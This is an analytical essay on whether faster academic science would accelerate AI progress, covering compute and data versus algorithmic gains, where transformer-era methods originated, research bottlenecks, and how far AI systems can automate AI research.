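Compute has also grown quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and the size of training datasets 2.5-fold. Compute's share of recent progress is uncertain because nobody can yet estimate precisely how fast methods improve. Compute would supply 59% of the growth in effective compute if methods improved threefold a year, and 41% if they improved tenfold.

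Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute an even larger role. They compared the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. Improvements in method shared across the industry amounted to a factor of 7.5 over this period, while the compute behind the best model in their data grew almost 5,000-fold.

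That 5,000-fold growth is far above the industry's trend of about 25-fold in two years, so their sample probably exaggerates compute's role. If we use 25 instead and compare it only with the shared improvements, compute's share is about 62%. Methods mattered much more for models behind the leaders. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell about 50-fold.

### Better data

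GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, as Ho guesses, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Scale dependence may explain some of the gain, and better data may explain much of the rest.

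Beren Millidge made the best-known case that most algorithmic progress comes from better data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages. They now select and clean the text carefully, and add a lot of text that other models generated for training. Millidge also thought that changes to the algorithms themselves were starting to matter more again by 2025, such as new forms of attention and a new training algorithm called Muon.

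A later experiment supports the claim about data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model-building recipes and public datasets from seven points between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was worth a factor of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was worth a factor of 3.7.

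Multiplying the two gains gives about 44-fold, but changing both together produced a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. In the ablations at MIT, too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains.

The balance could be different in a large model. A small model can store only so much, so it benefits greatly from carefully selected data, while a large one may learn more from a larger, lower-quality dataset. Patel and Han also point out that much of the work on recipes was meant instead to keep very large training runs from failing. A test on small models will not show the value of a change that makes it possible to use a hundred times the compute.

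Most of this data work is plainly applied. Building the 2025 dataset meant training a program to predict which web pages would improve a model's scores, then keeping those pages. This took many experiments but no new theory of learning. However, the datasets Patel and Han tested are mostly selections from the same web archive, and selection can improve a fixed collection only so far. Once those gains run out, companies would depend on text written by experts or by other models, which the experiment did not cover.

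### Reinforcement learning

These figures mainly describe pre-training, because companies publish little about how much compute they use afterwards. The figures therefore leave out much of the progress since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models would with about ten times the pre-training compute, although the reasoning models cost more to use.

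In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used charts published by OpenAI to examine where this gain came from. He concluded that most of it came from letting the model think for longer, which reinforcement learning had made worthwhile. Raising a model's score on a school mathematics contest from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times as much compute for thinking, or about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take roughly a million times as much reinforcement learning.

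Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worth the money at first, because companies had been spending so little on it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, making it ten times larger raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once it takes as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and expected progress from scaling reinforcement learning to slow.

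The large gains on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath in 2026 came after Ord wrote. Outsiders can't tell how much of these gains came from reinforcement learning, longer thinking, better data or larger base models, but progress clearly did not stall. Ord's estimate also describes scaling up one set of methods. Better reinforcement learning algorithms can change the slope of the curve, as the transformer did in pre-training.

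Reasoning training works only on a strong base model, so it also belongs with the improvements that help more at larger scale, though nobody has measured how its benefit grows as carefully as for the others.

### Large ideas that need scale

This accounting supports the first position's claim about compute, but not its claim that methods advance through many small improvements. If methods supplied about 42% of the growth in effective compute up to 2023, and mixture of experts and the small changes supplied 12% of that share, then together they supplied only about 5% of the total growth. A defender can partly answer this by counting the patient work on data, which is applied and seems to have contributed more than most changes to the model.

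The second position has a similar problem. Hyperparameter transfer is one of the small improvements, with a measured speed-up of about 1.3-fold. To bring AGI much closer within the scaling paradigm, basic science would have to produce an improvement on the scale of the transformer or make compute much cheaper.

The change from the LSTM to the transformer contributed more to measured progress than everything else combined, which supports people who expect a new paradigm. But it contributed that much because companies then scaled it up. At the size of the MIT ablations, the modern transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of only 7.9. If somebody had invented the transformer in 2012, the benefit would have been modest for several years, until there was enough compute to use it. The date of a large idea can therefore matter less than its share of total progress suggests.

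That reasoning applies less to an idea that arrives now, when the data centres already exist, although the idea's advantage might barely show in small experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the history as weak evidence against extrapolating from past progress in methods. Two improvements in eleven years are too few to give a reliable rate, and the next could come in a year or in twenty.

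A funder cannot tell from any of these figures whether basic research produced the large ideas. The transformer's factor of 352 would be the same whether its inventors wanted to understand language or only to build a faster translation system.

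## Where the ideas came from

The eight inventors of the transformer worked at Google and wanted a better and faster translation system, so their research was applied by the OECD's definition. But they built the transformer mostly from methods that other researchers, many of them at universities, had published. Other methods used in leading language models have similarly mixed histories, at least where developers disclose how their models work.

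### Attention and the transformer

In early 2014, a typical neural translation system used two networks. The first compressed a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the second wrote the translation from that list. These systems translated long sentences poorly. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) guessed that the fixed length was the cause.

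Bahdanau was at Jacobs University Bremen, and his co-authors were at the Université de Montréal. Their system kept a separate list of numbers for every word of the original. Before writing each word of the translation, it took a weighted average of those lists, giving the most weight to the words that mattered at that point. On a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations, this form of attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and the best version did no worse on long sentences than on short ones. A conventional system scored higher, at 33.3, partly because the neural one had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language.

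The network still read the sentence one word at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the word-by-word reading and relied on attention alone. A network like an LSTM needs 50 successive steps to read 50 words, but a transformer can compare all the words with one another at once, which suits graphics chips. The paper's smaller model beat Facebook's rival system at English-to-German translation with about a third of the training compute. The larger one trained for three and a half days on eight chips, which a well-equipped university group could have afforded.

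Vaswani and colleagues list the other parts they used. Universities had produced most of them:

- Adam, the training algorithm
- layer normalisation
- dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't simply memorise its examples
- a way of splitting rare words into pieces

Microsoft researchers had contributed connections that let information skip a layer, and Google researchers a technique that discourages overconfident predictions. Including attention, five of the seven borrowed parts came mainly from universities, though the count depends on how the design is divided up.

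### The Adam optimiser

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, who were at the universities of Amsterdam and Toronto, wanted an efficient general way to adjust a model's weights. During training, the gradient tells the algorithm which way to move each weight and how steeply the error changes. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients, m, and another of their squares, v. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, it then moves the weight by

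step = α × m / √v

where α is the learning rate. If the recent gradients agree, m / √v is close to 1 and the weight moves by nearly the full α. If they keep changing sign, they cancel out in m but not in v, so the weight hardly moves.

Kingma and Ba made Adam by combining two earlier methods. One came from a 2011 journal article, but they could cite the other only as a lecture in Geoffrey Hinton's online course. They proved that Adam works on a class of simple problems, and acknowledged that the proof did not extend to neural networks. In 2018, researchers at Google found a mistake in the proof. By then Adam was the usual choice for training language models because it worked well in practice, and people kept using it.

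### Mixture of experts and FlashAttention

The mixture of experts dates from 1991. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) credits it to Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton, who worked at MIT and the University of Toronto. They trained several small networks together with a "gating" network that learned which of them to rely on for each input.

In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) used this idea to build bigger models. Nearly all of them worked at Google Brain. Their gating network chose a few experts from a pool of up to thousands, so a model could store far more without doing much more calculation. After the same number of passes through the data, one version beat the best published result on a language test with 6% as much computation.

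Shazeer and colleagues also explained why similar proposals had achieved so little. Graphics chips are good at arithmetic but slow at choosing between paths. Earlier researchers had also worked with at most 600,000 images, too few to train a very large model. And each expert sees only a fraction of the examples. If the gating network picks 4 of 256 experts for each of 1,024 examples, the average expert gets 16, too few for a chip to process efficiently. The team solved this by using many chips and pooling their examples.

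FlashAttention, another method that depends on how chips work, came from Stanford and the University at Buffalo (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022). Attention over 1,000 tokens produces a table of a million numbers. The usual program wrote this table to the chip's large, slow memory and then read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit into the chip's small, fast memory, and later recalculates some values instead of storing them.

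In a test on a version of GPT-2, FlashAttention increased the arithmetic by 13% but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Dao and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any exact method could improve on theirs. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, puts the typical speed-up over a standard program at two- to threefold. Estimates of algorithmic progress that count arithmetic operations would miss this speed-up and show FlashAttention as a slight loss.

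### Rotary encoding and human preferences

Attention by itself ignores the order of words, so a transformer needs some way to mark their positions. In April 2021, Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a Shenzhen company that makes customer-service software, published rotary position encoding. *TransforMatcher* (Kim, Min and Cho, 2022) explains that the aim was to make the comparison between two tokens depend on how far apart they are, not on where they are in the text. Su's team did this by rotating each token's numbers, in pairs, by an angle proportional to the token's position. At 10 degrees per position, tokens 3 and 5 differ by 20 degrees, and so do tokens 103 and 105.

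*The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024) reports that the method beat the original transformer at translation and clearly beat BERT on three of six other datasets. Google adopted it for its PaLM model a year after Su's team put their paper online. The references in *Reorganizing attention-space geometry with expressive attention* (2024) date the journal version to 2024, so faster peer review would have made no difference to PaLM.

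Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train systems for goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. It estimated the chance that the person would prefer the first clip as

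P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards for the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the chance is 73%. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

The formula goes back to a 1952 statistics paper, and psychologists later used a similar rule to describe how people choose. Christiano and colleagues write that they followed the basic approach that Riad Akrour and colleagues at French public institutions published in 2012 and 2014. The main contribution of Christiano's group was making it work with deep networks and on much harder tasks.

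### Basic, applied or both

In the table, "frontier use" means the first leading language model whose developers reported using the method. A paper counts as "both" if it offered a practical improvement and a general result or way of learning that would have been valuable without any particular product.

| Method | First paper | Institutions | Stated aim | Years to frontier use | Type and reason |
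|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2014 | Bremen, Montréal | Better translation, especially of long sentences | 4 (GPT) | Applied: it fixed a fault in translation systems |
| Adam | 2014 | Amsterdam, Toronto | Efficient training of many kinds of model | 3.5 (GPT) | Both: a practical tool with a general analysis |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google; one author also at Toronto | Better translation with faster training | 1 (GPT) | Applied: the team judged designs by their scores |
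| Mixture of experts, original | 1991 | MIT, Toronto | Dividing a task among specialised networks | 30 (GLaM) | Both: a general way of learning, tested on speech |
| Mixture of experts, sparse | 2017 | Google, Jagiellonian University | Larger models without much more computation | 5 (GLaM) | Applied: it overcame engineering obstacles |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology | Marking relative positions | 1 (PaLM) | Applied: the mathematics served a better model |
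| FlashAttention | 2022 | Stanford, Buffalo | Faster attention with less memory | Under 1 (Llama) | Both: a working program and a proof of its limits |
| Human preferences | 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Teaching goals that nobody can write as a formula | 4.5 (InstructGPT) | Applied: it made a known approach work at scale |

Universities produced the work in half of the rows, and companies produced the rest. None of it is basic research in the strict sense, since all the researchers had some practical use in mind. The clearest basic research is older. The statistics that Christiano's team used to model human preferences were 65 years old at the time, and the theory that Dao's team used to count memory accesses dates from 1988. Both already existed in 2015, so faster science that year would not have made them available sooner.

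These are all successful methods, and a list of failed ideas might have a different balance. The balance also depends on how far back each idea is traced. Someone who traced the mixture of experts only to 2017, for example, would call it a company's invention.

### Who builds models and who writes papers

Companies now build most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and most of the rest were collaborations. Universities still wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024, while companies wrote 11.5%.

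Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of leading conference papers with at least one company author rose more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

Stanford HAI attributes 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 to industry, but only 6 of the top 100 of 2024. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the six presumably exclude papers that companies wrote with universities. The fall could mean that companies publish less of their best work, or that other researchers find it less useful. The 2024 list may also change as papers gain citations.

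None of these figures measures where ideas come from. A company that took every method from university papers would still get the credit for the model it built.

### What citations can prove

Citations seem to offer a more direct test. *The Increasing Linkage between U.S. Technology and Public Science* (Narin, Hamilton and Olivastro, 1997) found that 73% of the scientific papers cited in American industry patents came from universities, government laboratories and other public institutions. *The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) traced citations from 4.8 million American patents and connected 61% of the patents to an earlier research paper, sometimes through several other patents. Computer science was among the fields closest to patented inventions in these chains, and pure mathematics was among the furthest.

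These studies cover technology in general, and AI companies keep many of their most valuable methods out of both papers and patents. Researchers also cite work for many reasons. The transformer paper, for example, cites the LSTM, which the transformer was meant to replace. Patent examiners and lawyers add citations to papers that the inventor may never have read.

Citations also miss some influences. Kingma and Ba cited a lecture that had no published paper behind it, and they could easily have left it out. Reference lists don't record the academic training of the researchers a company hires.

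A citation can't show how long the work would have taken without the cited research, even if that research was essential. The acknowledgements in the Adam paper come closer, stating that the paper "would probably not have existed without the support of Google Deepmind". So a method that looks purely academic in the table may have needed a company's help.

### When two groups find the same thing

The counterfactual effect of a discovery depends on how soon someone else would have made it. Historians call it simultaneous discovery when people independently reach the same result at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 examples, including calculus and the theory of natural selection.

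Machine learning has several well-documented cases:

- In 2014, a Montréal group and a Google group both described the two-network translation system that attention later improved. Their papers came out about three months apart.
- Kingma and a colleague at Amsterdam published the variational autoencoder, a method for generating images and other data, in December 2013. DeepMind researchers published essentially the same idea the next month.
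- In September and October 2022, groups at the University of Texas, New York University and Meta published closely related versions of flow matching, which many image generators now use.
- In June 2023, a hobbyist and a team at Meta both found that they could extend a model's context window by shrinking the position numbers in rotary encoding.

*Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier method that, like FlashAttention, computed attention exactly and saved memory. Two Google researchers published it in December 2021, about five months before FlashAttention. They focused on saving memory, but the large gain in speed came from Dao's team.

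No other group is known to have published the transformer in 2017, but several were close. Vaswani and colleagues name three designs, from Google, DeepMind and Facebook, that also tried to avoid processing text word by word. Researchers at Google and elsewhere had already used attention within a single text, in a few cases without a network that processes words in sequence. If the Google team had worked on something else, another group would probably have found a similar design within a few years, though this is a guess.

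Other ideas became practical only when hardware improved. Bahdanau and colleagues mention a 1997 proposal by Forcada and Ñeco to translate with neural networks in much the same way as the 2014 systems. It had little effect at the time because computers were too slow and the networks too small. The mixture of experts took even longer to become practical. Finding an idea five years earlier changes very little if there isn't yet enough compute to use it. Once the hardware is good enough, several groups are likely to notice the idea at about the same time, which may be one reason simultaneous discovery is so common in machine learning.

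FlashAttention fits this pattern less well. Dao and colleagues describe its two main techniques as well established, and companies had been running transformers on suitable chips for nearly five years. During that time Google, OpenAI and Nvidia had good reasons to make attention faster. The savings were smaller when models were small and texts were short, but somebody could probably still have written FlashAttention a year or two earlier.

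### What companies no longer publish

All the methods in the table date from 2022 or earlier. Since then, the leading companies have disclosed much less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. That spring, the *Washington Post* reported that Google had told its AI researchers to share papers only after their work had gone into products. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

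According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. In 2020, about as many models came with open training code as without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose the parameter counts or the amount of training data for several of their largest models.

This secrecy makes it hard to say where ideas come from now, even with a tally of published methods. Academic science matters more than it seems if companies are using university research without saying so, but less if they are making most of their important discoveries themselves and keeping them private.

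Developers who do disclose their methods still use open research. In May 2023, a Stanford group published direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human choices without a separate network to predict them. Meta used it in Llama 3 less than a year later. Keller Jordan developed the Muon training algorithm in public in late 2024 with collaborators including researchers at MIT, and the Chinese company Moonshot used a version of it to train its Kimi K2 model in 2025. But the companies that disclose their methods may be the ones that borrow most from open research.

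Secrecy also limits what academics can contribute. The Berkeley group that cheaply reproduced reasoning training did so within days of DeepSeek publishing its method. If DeepSeek had kept the method secret, as OpenAI had, university researchers would have spent longer working out what a company already knew. If companies publish less, more academic work will go into rediscovering their methods, and a faster university system would add less.

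### The record and the argument from applied research

Premise 3 of the argument, that applied work on AI draws little on new basic science, is largely right about basic research in the strict sense. Nearly all the researchers in the table wanted to build something better, and the basic results they used were mostly decades old. But the premise doesn't extend to academic science, because universities produced half of the methods in the table and most of the parts that went into the transformer. A funder who improves universities also speeds up applied research like Bahdanau's and Dao's.

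Near-ties between universities and companies give some support to Premise 4, that companies would soon make any necessary discovery themselves. In the closest cases, losing the university group would have delayed the field by weeks or months. FlashAttention is evidence against the premise, because companies had the motive, the chips and the techniques for years before a university group developed the idea. Its two- to threefold speed-up was useful, but AGI probably would not have depended on it.

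The near-ties may also make premise 4 look stronger than it is. The companies that finished just behind a university, or just ahead of one, had read the same papers and hired from the same laboratories. Removing one university group would have left those shared sources in place. But a funder who speeds up every university changes the papers and the supply of researchers that all the groups share, so the winner and the runner-up might both finish sooner, by an amount we can't infer from the few weeks between them.

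## What limits AI research now

Faster university research would give AI companies more ideas to build on, but they would reach AGI sooner only if a lack of ideas is holding them back. To improve a model, a company also needs engineers who can turn an idea into working code, and compute to test whether the idea helps.

### Three possible limits

Suppose a lab gets 100 promising ideas a year, has enough engineers to build 60 of them, and has enough chips to test 30. More ideas or more engineers would not increase the number of ideas it can test, but doubling its chips would raise that number to 60. Doubling the chips again would not help, because the engineers can build only 60.

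If a shortage of new ideas limits AI research, better science speeds up progress even when companies buy no extra chips. If engineering labour is the limit, progress should jump once AI systems can write good code. If compute for experiments is the limit, progress should follow the supply of chips, and neither better science nor faster programming would help much.

Real labs have some flexibility. A researcher can think for a month to avoid an expensive experiment, or run a hundred cheap experiments instead of thinking. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 in the lab above, where every test needs fixed amounts of everything, and it is higher when one input can more easily replace another. For three equally important inputs, a standard formula is

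F = ((I^ρ + L^ρ + K^ρ) / 3)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here F is research output, I is ideas, L is engineering labour and K is compute for experiments. (At σ = 1, the formula becomes the cube root of I × L × K.) Suppose the lab starts with one unit of each input and then gets more ideas while labour and compute stay fixed.

| σ | Gain from doubling ideas | Gain from unlimited ideas |
|---|---|---|
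| 0.2 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 26% | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30% | No ceiling |

When compute and ideas are poor substitutes, doubling ideas adds little, and even an unlimited supply adds hardly more. The gain also depends on how much of each a lab starts with. At σ = 0.2, a lab with half a unit of compute would gain about 1% from doubling its ideas, while a lab with half a unit of ideas would gain 57%.

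### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

Ideas are hard to count, so economists have instead estimated how far labour as a whole, including the people who think of the ideas, can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

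Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that decade. If compute and labour can easily replace each other, companies should have used far more compute per employee as a result. In the simpler of two models, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that compute per employee rises about sixfold when the price of compute halves relative to wages. If that is right, extra researchers could also make up for a shortage of chips.

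Their other model counts large experiments instead of raw compute. To find out whether a method works in a leading model, a company may have to test it on a model nearly as big, and leading models keep growing. The number of such tests a company can run is

E = x × K_res / K_train

where K_res is its research compute, K_train is the compute it uses to train its models, and x is the saving from smaller tests. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, x is 1,000. In this model the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra researchers would then achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

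The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions and are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments nearly constant. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates of σ would not change, but they could if the true ratio changed over time.

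Even the estimate of 2.58 is fragile. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. A value below 1 implies a ceiling on what extra labour can add. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

Companies behave as if they want more compute. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But much of that compute serves customers, and staff numbers at leading AI companies also grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

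Science could matter even if compute is the limit. In the formula for E, doubling x has the same effect as doubling research compute. Scaling laws and µP raise x because they let developers learn about a large model from small ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists better extrapolation from small experiments as one way around a compute bottleneck, along with experiments and methods that need less compute. However, the transformer's advantage was much smaller in small models, so small tests can miss the improvements that matter most. A theory that predicted which advantages grow with scale would be very valuable to a company short of chips.

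### Chips or engineers?

In an online exchange in early 2025, two commentators argued about whether experiments are limited by compute or by engineers. One thought compute was the limit, because AI companies have plenty of money and would have hired more ordinary engineers if they were short of them. This commentator added that the companies' chips are already busy, and that AI systems doing engineering would use some of the same compute. The scarce skill, in this view, was choosing the right method and making it work with everything else in a huge system. The commentator thought making engineering ten times faster might double what the whole staff could achieve, but would not increase it tenfold.

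The other commentator replied that engineering is most of the labour in AI research, and that companies want fast engineers about as much as they want scientists. Hiring a few more people would add much less than workers who are ten times as fast, never stop and cost very little. Good engineers can also reduce the compute that experiments need. AI labour already looked affordable, since 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each running a quarter of the time, would have cost about $400,000 a year.

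The commentator who stressed compute also doubted that AI would soon speed up difficult engineering. That doubt now looks wrong, but the claim that good judgement is scarce has held up better.

People also disagree about how much faster AI would improve if its researchers became more productive. Anthropic's staff report a roughly fourfold gain from using AI, and the company estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough, if it means people do all their work five times faster.

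We can compare these estimates by assuming that progress grows as a fixed power of labour productivity. The exponent is about 0.19 on Anthropic's estimate (log 2 / log 40) and 0.43 on Redwood's (log 2 / log 5). A true fourfold gain in productivity would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

### AI systems that do research

The fourfold gain comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain too. By Anthropic's count, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026, up from a few per cent before its programming tool, Claude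 Code, came out in February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct the coding and review the results.

Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

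OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that the 81-page system card, the technical report released with the model, does not mention this contribution.

Outsiders cannot easily check either company's claims. Anthropic had also relied on staff opinions earlier in the year, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

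### An outside test of open-ended research

In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs too much from what a model was built to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then helped grade the result as a conference reviewer would.

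The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. But the human reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the reviewers said these ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when they developed them. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and neither started again with a new approach. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

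AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also left more than half of their model budgets unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole budget in about two days but made many of the same mistakes.

Two questions are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own solutions. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Kirgis and colleagues also admit that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If companies mostly need to improve well-defined scores, agents could greatly speed up that development even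 if they can't write good papers.

Newer models still have trouble with some real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI can speed up research, which produces still better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

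The calculation assumes that the efficiency of AI methods and the research effort to improve them have both tripled each year. If so, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows. Doubling efficiency raises the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, by about 4.5 points. For AI to double research effort by itself, each one-point gain therefore has to increase that effort by about 15%.

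The actual productivity gain seems to be about 9% per index point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, so each point multiplies productivity by 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by only about half. Progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and chips.

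This is a very rough estimate. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, and their answers were about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Labour is also only one input to research, so a fourfold gain in labour productivity would raise total research effort by less than fourfold. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and recent gains may be larger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

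Even strong feedback might not last if AI could improve only part of the process. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI cuts one step's compute to almost nothing. Training becomes about twice as efficient, but then the gains stop until somebody improves the other step.

Other recent models leave out some possible limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines when AI can replace human researchers, but leaves out compute for experiments, which it acknowledges could be a bottleneck. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calculates AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency, so better methods increase the number of AI workers but not their ability. More copies of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could have run more experiments, but they might well have given up on the same ideas.

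### Cheap engineering and the value of ideas

If AI speeds up engineering, basic science could become more valuable. Suppose a project takes ten days, with one day for deciding what to try and nine for building and testing it. A scientific finding that halves the time for deciding saves half a day, or 5% of the total. If AI then makes building and testing ten times faster, the project takes only 1.9 days, and the same finding saves 26%.

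This depends on what takes up the nine days. If most of that time is spent waiting for chips, faster coding will not shorten it much, and compute will still be the limit.

Whether basic science helps also depends on which ideas are scarce. Anthropic says that its employees, working with Claude, now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. It says people are still better than Claude at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had a similar weakness. If companies mainly lack good judgement, a university that publishes more ideas only adds to the backlog. It could help more by working out which methods will succeed in large models, or by training people to have good judgement.

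AI might also learn to make these choices. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

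The AI reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest a way to train AI to do better research. If AI can recognise poor research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could use its reviews as a reward in reinforcement learning. However, both papers in the study were bad, so it can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

If AI learns to find and develop good ideas, human science may soon stop affecting the pace of AI research. Anthropic expects that once AI can build its own successors, progress will depend on compute and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods. But an AI that could replace the best human researchers might already be close to AGI. Until such an AI exists, human discoveries could still bring AGI closer by helping to create it.

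Anthropic also argues that AI can advance quickly without good research judgement, because most progress consists of scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. That describes the daily work, but Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gain in efficiency to two ideas, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. A company could automate nearly all of its daily work and still have to wait for another idea as important as those two.

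### How to find out

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If doubling both would help far more than doubling either alone, labour and compute are probably poor substitutes. A more reliable but more expensive test would give teams randomly chosen amounts of each.

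Neither test would separate ideas from engineering, because researchers supply both. A company could instead give some teams early access to unpublished university findings, give others extra compute, and compare their progress. The gain from the findings would directly measure what faster academic science is worth to that company.

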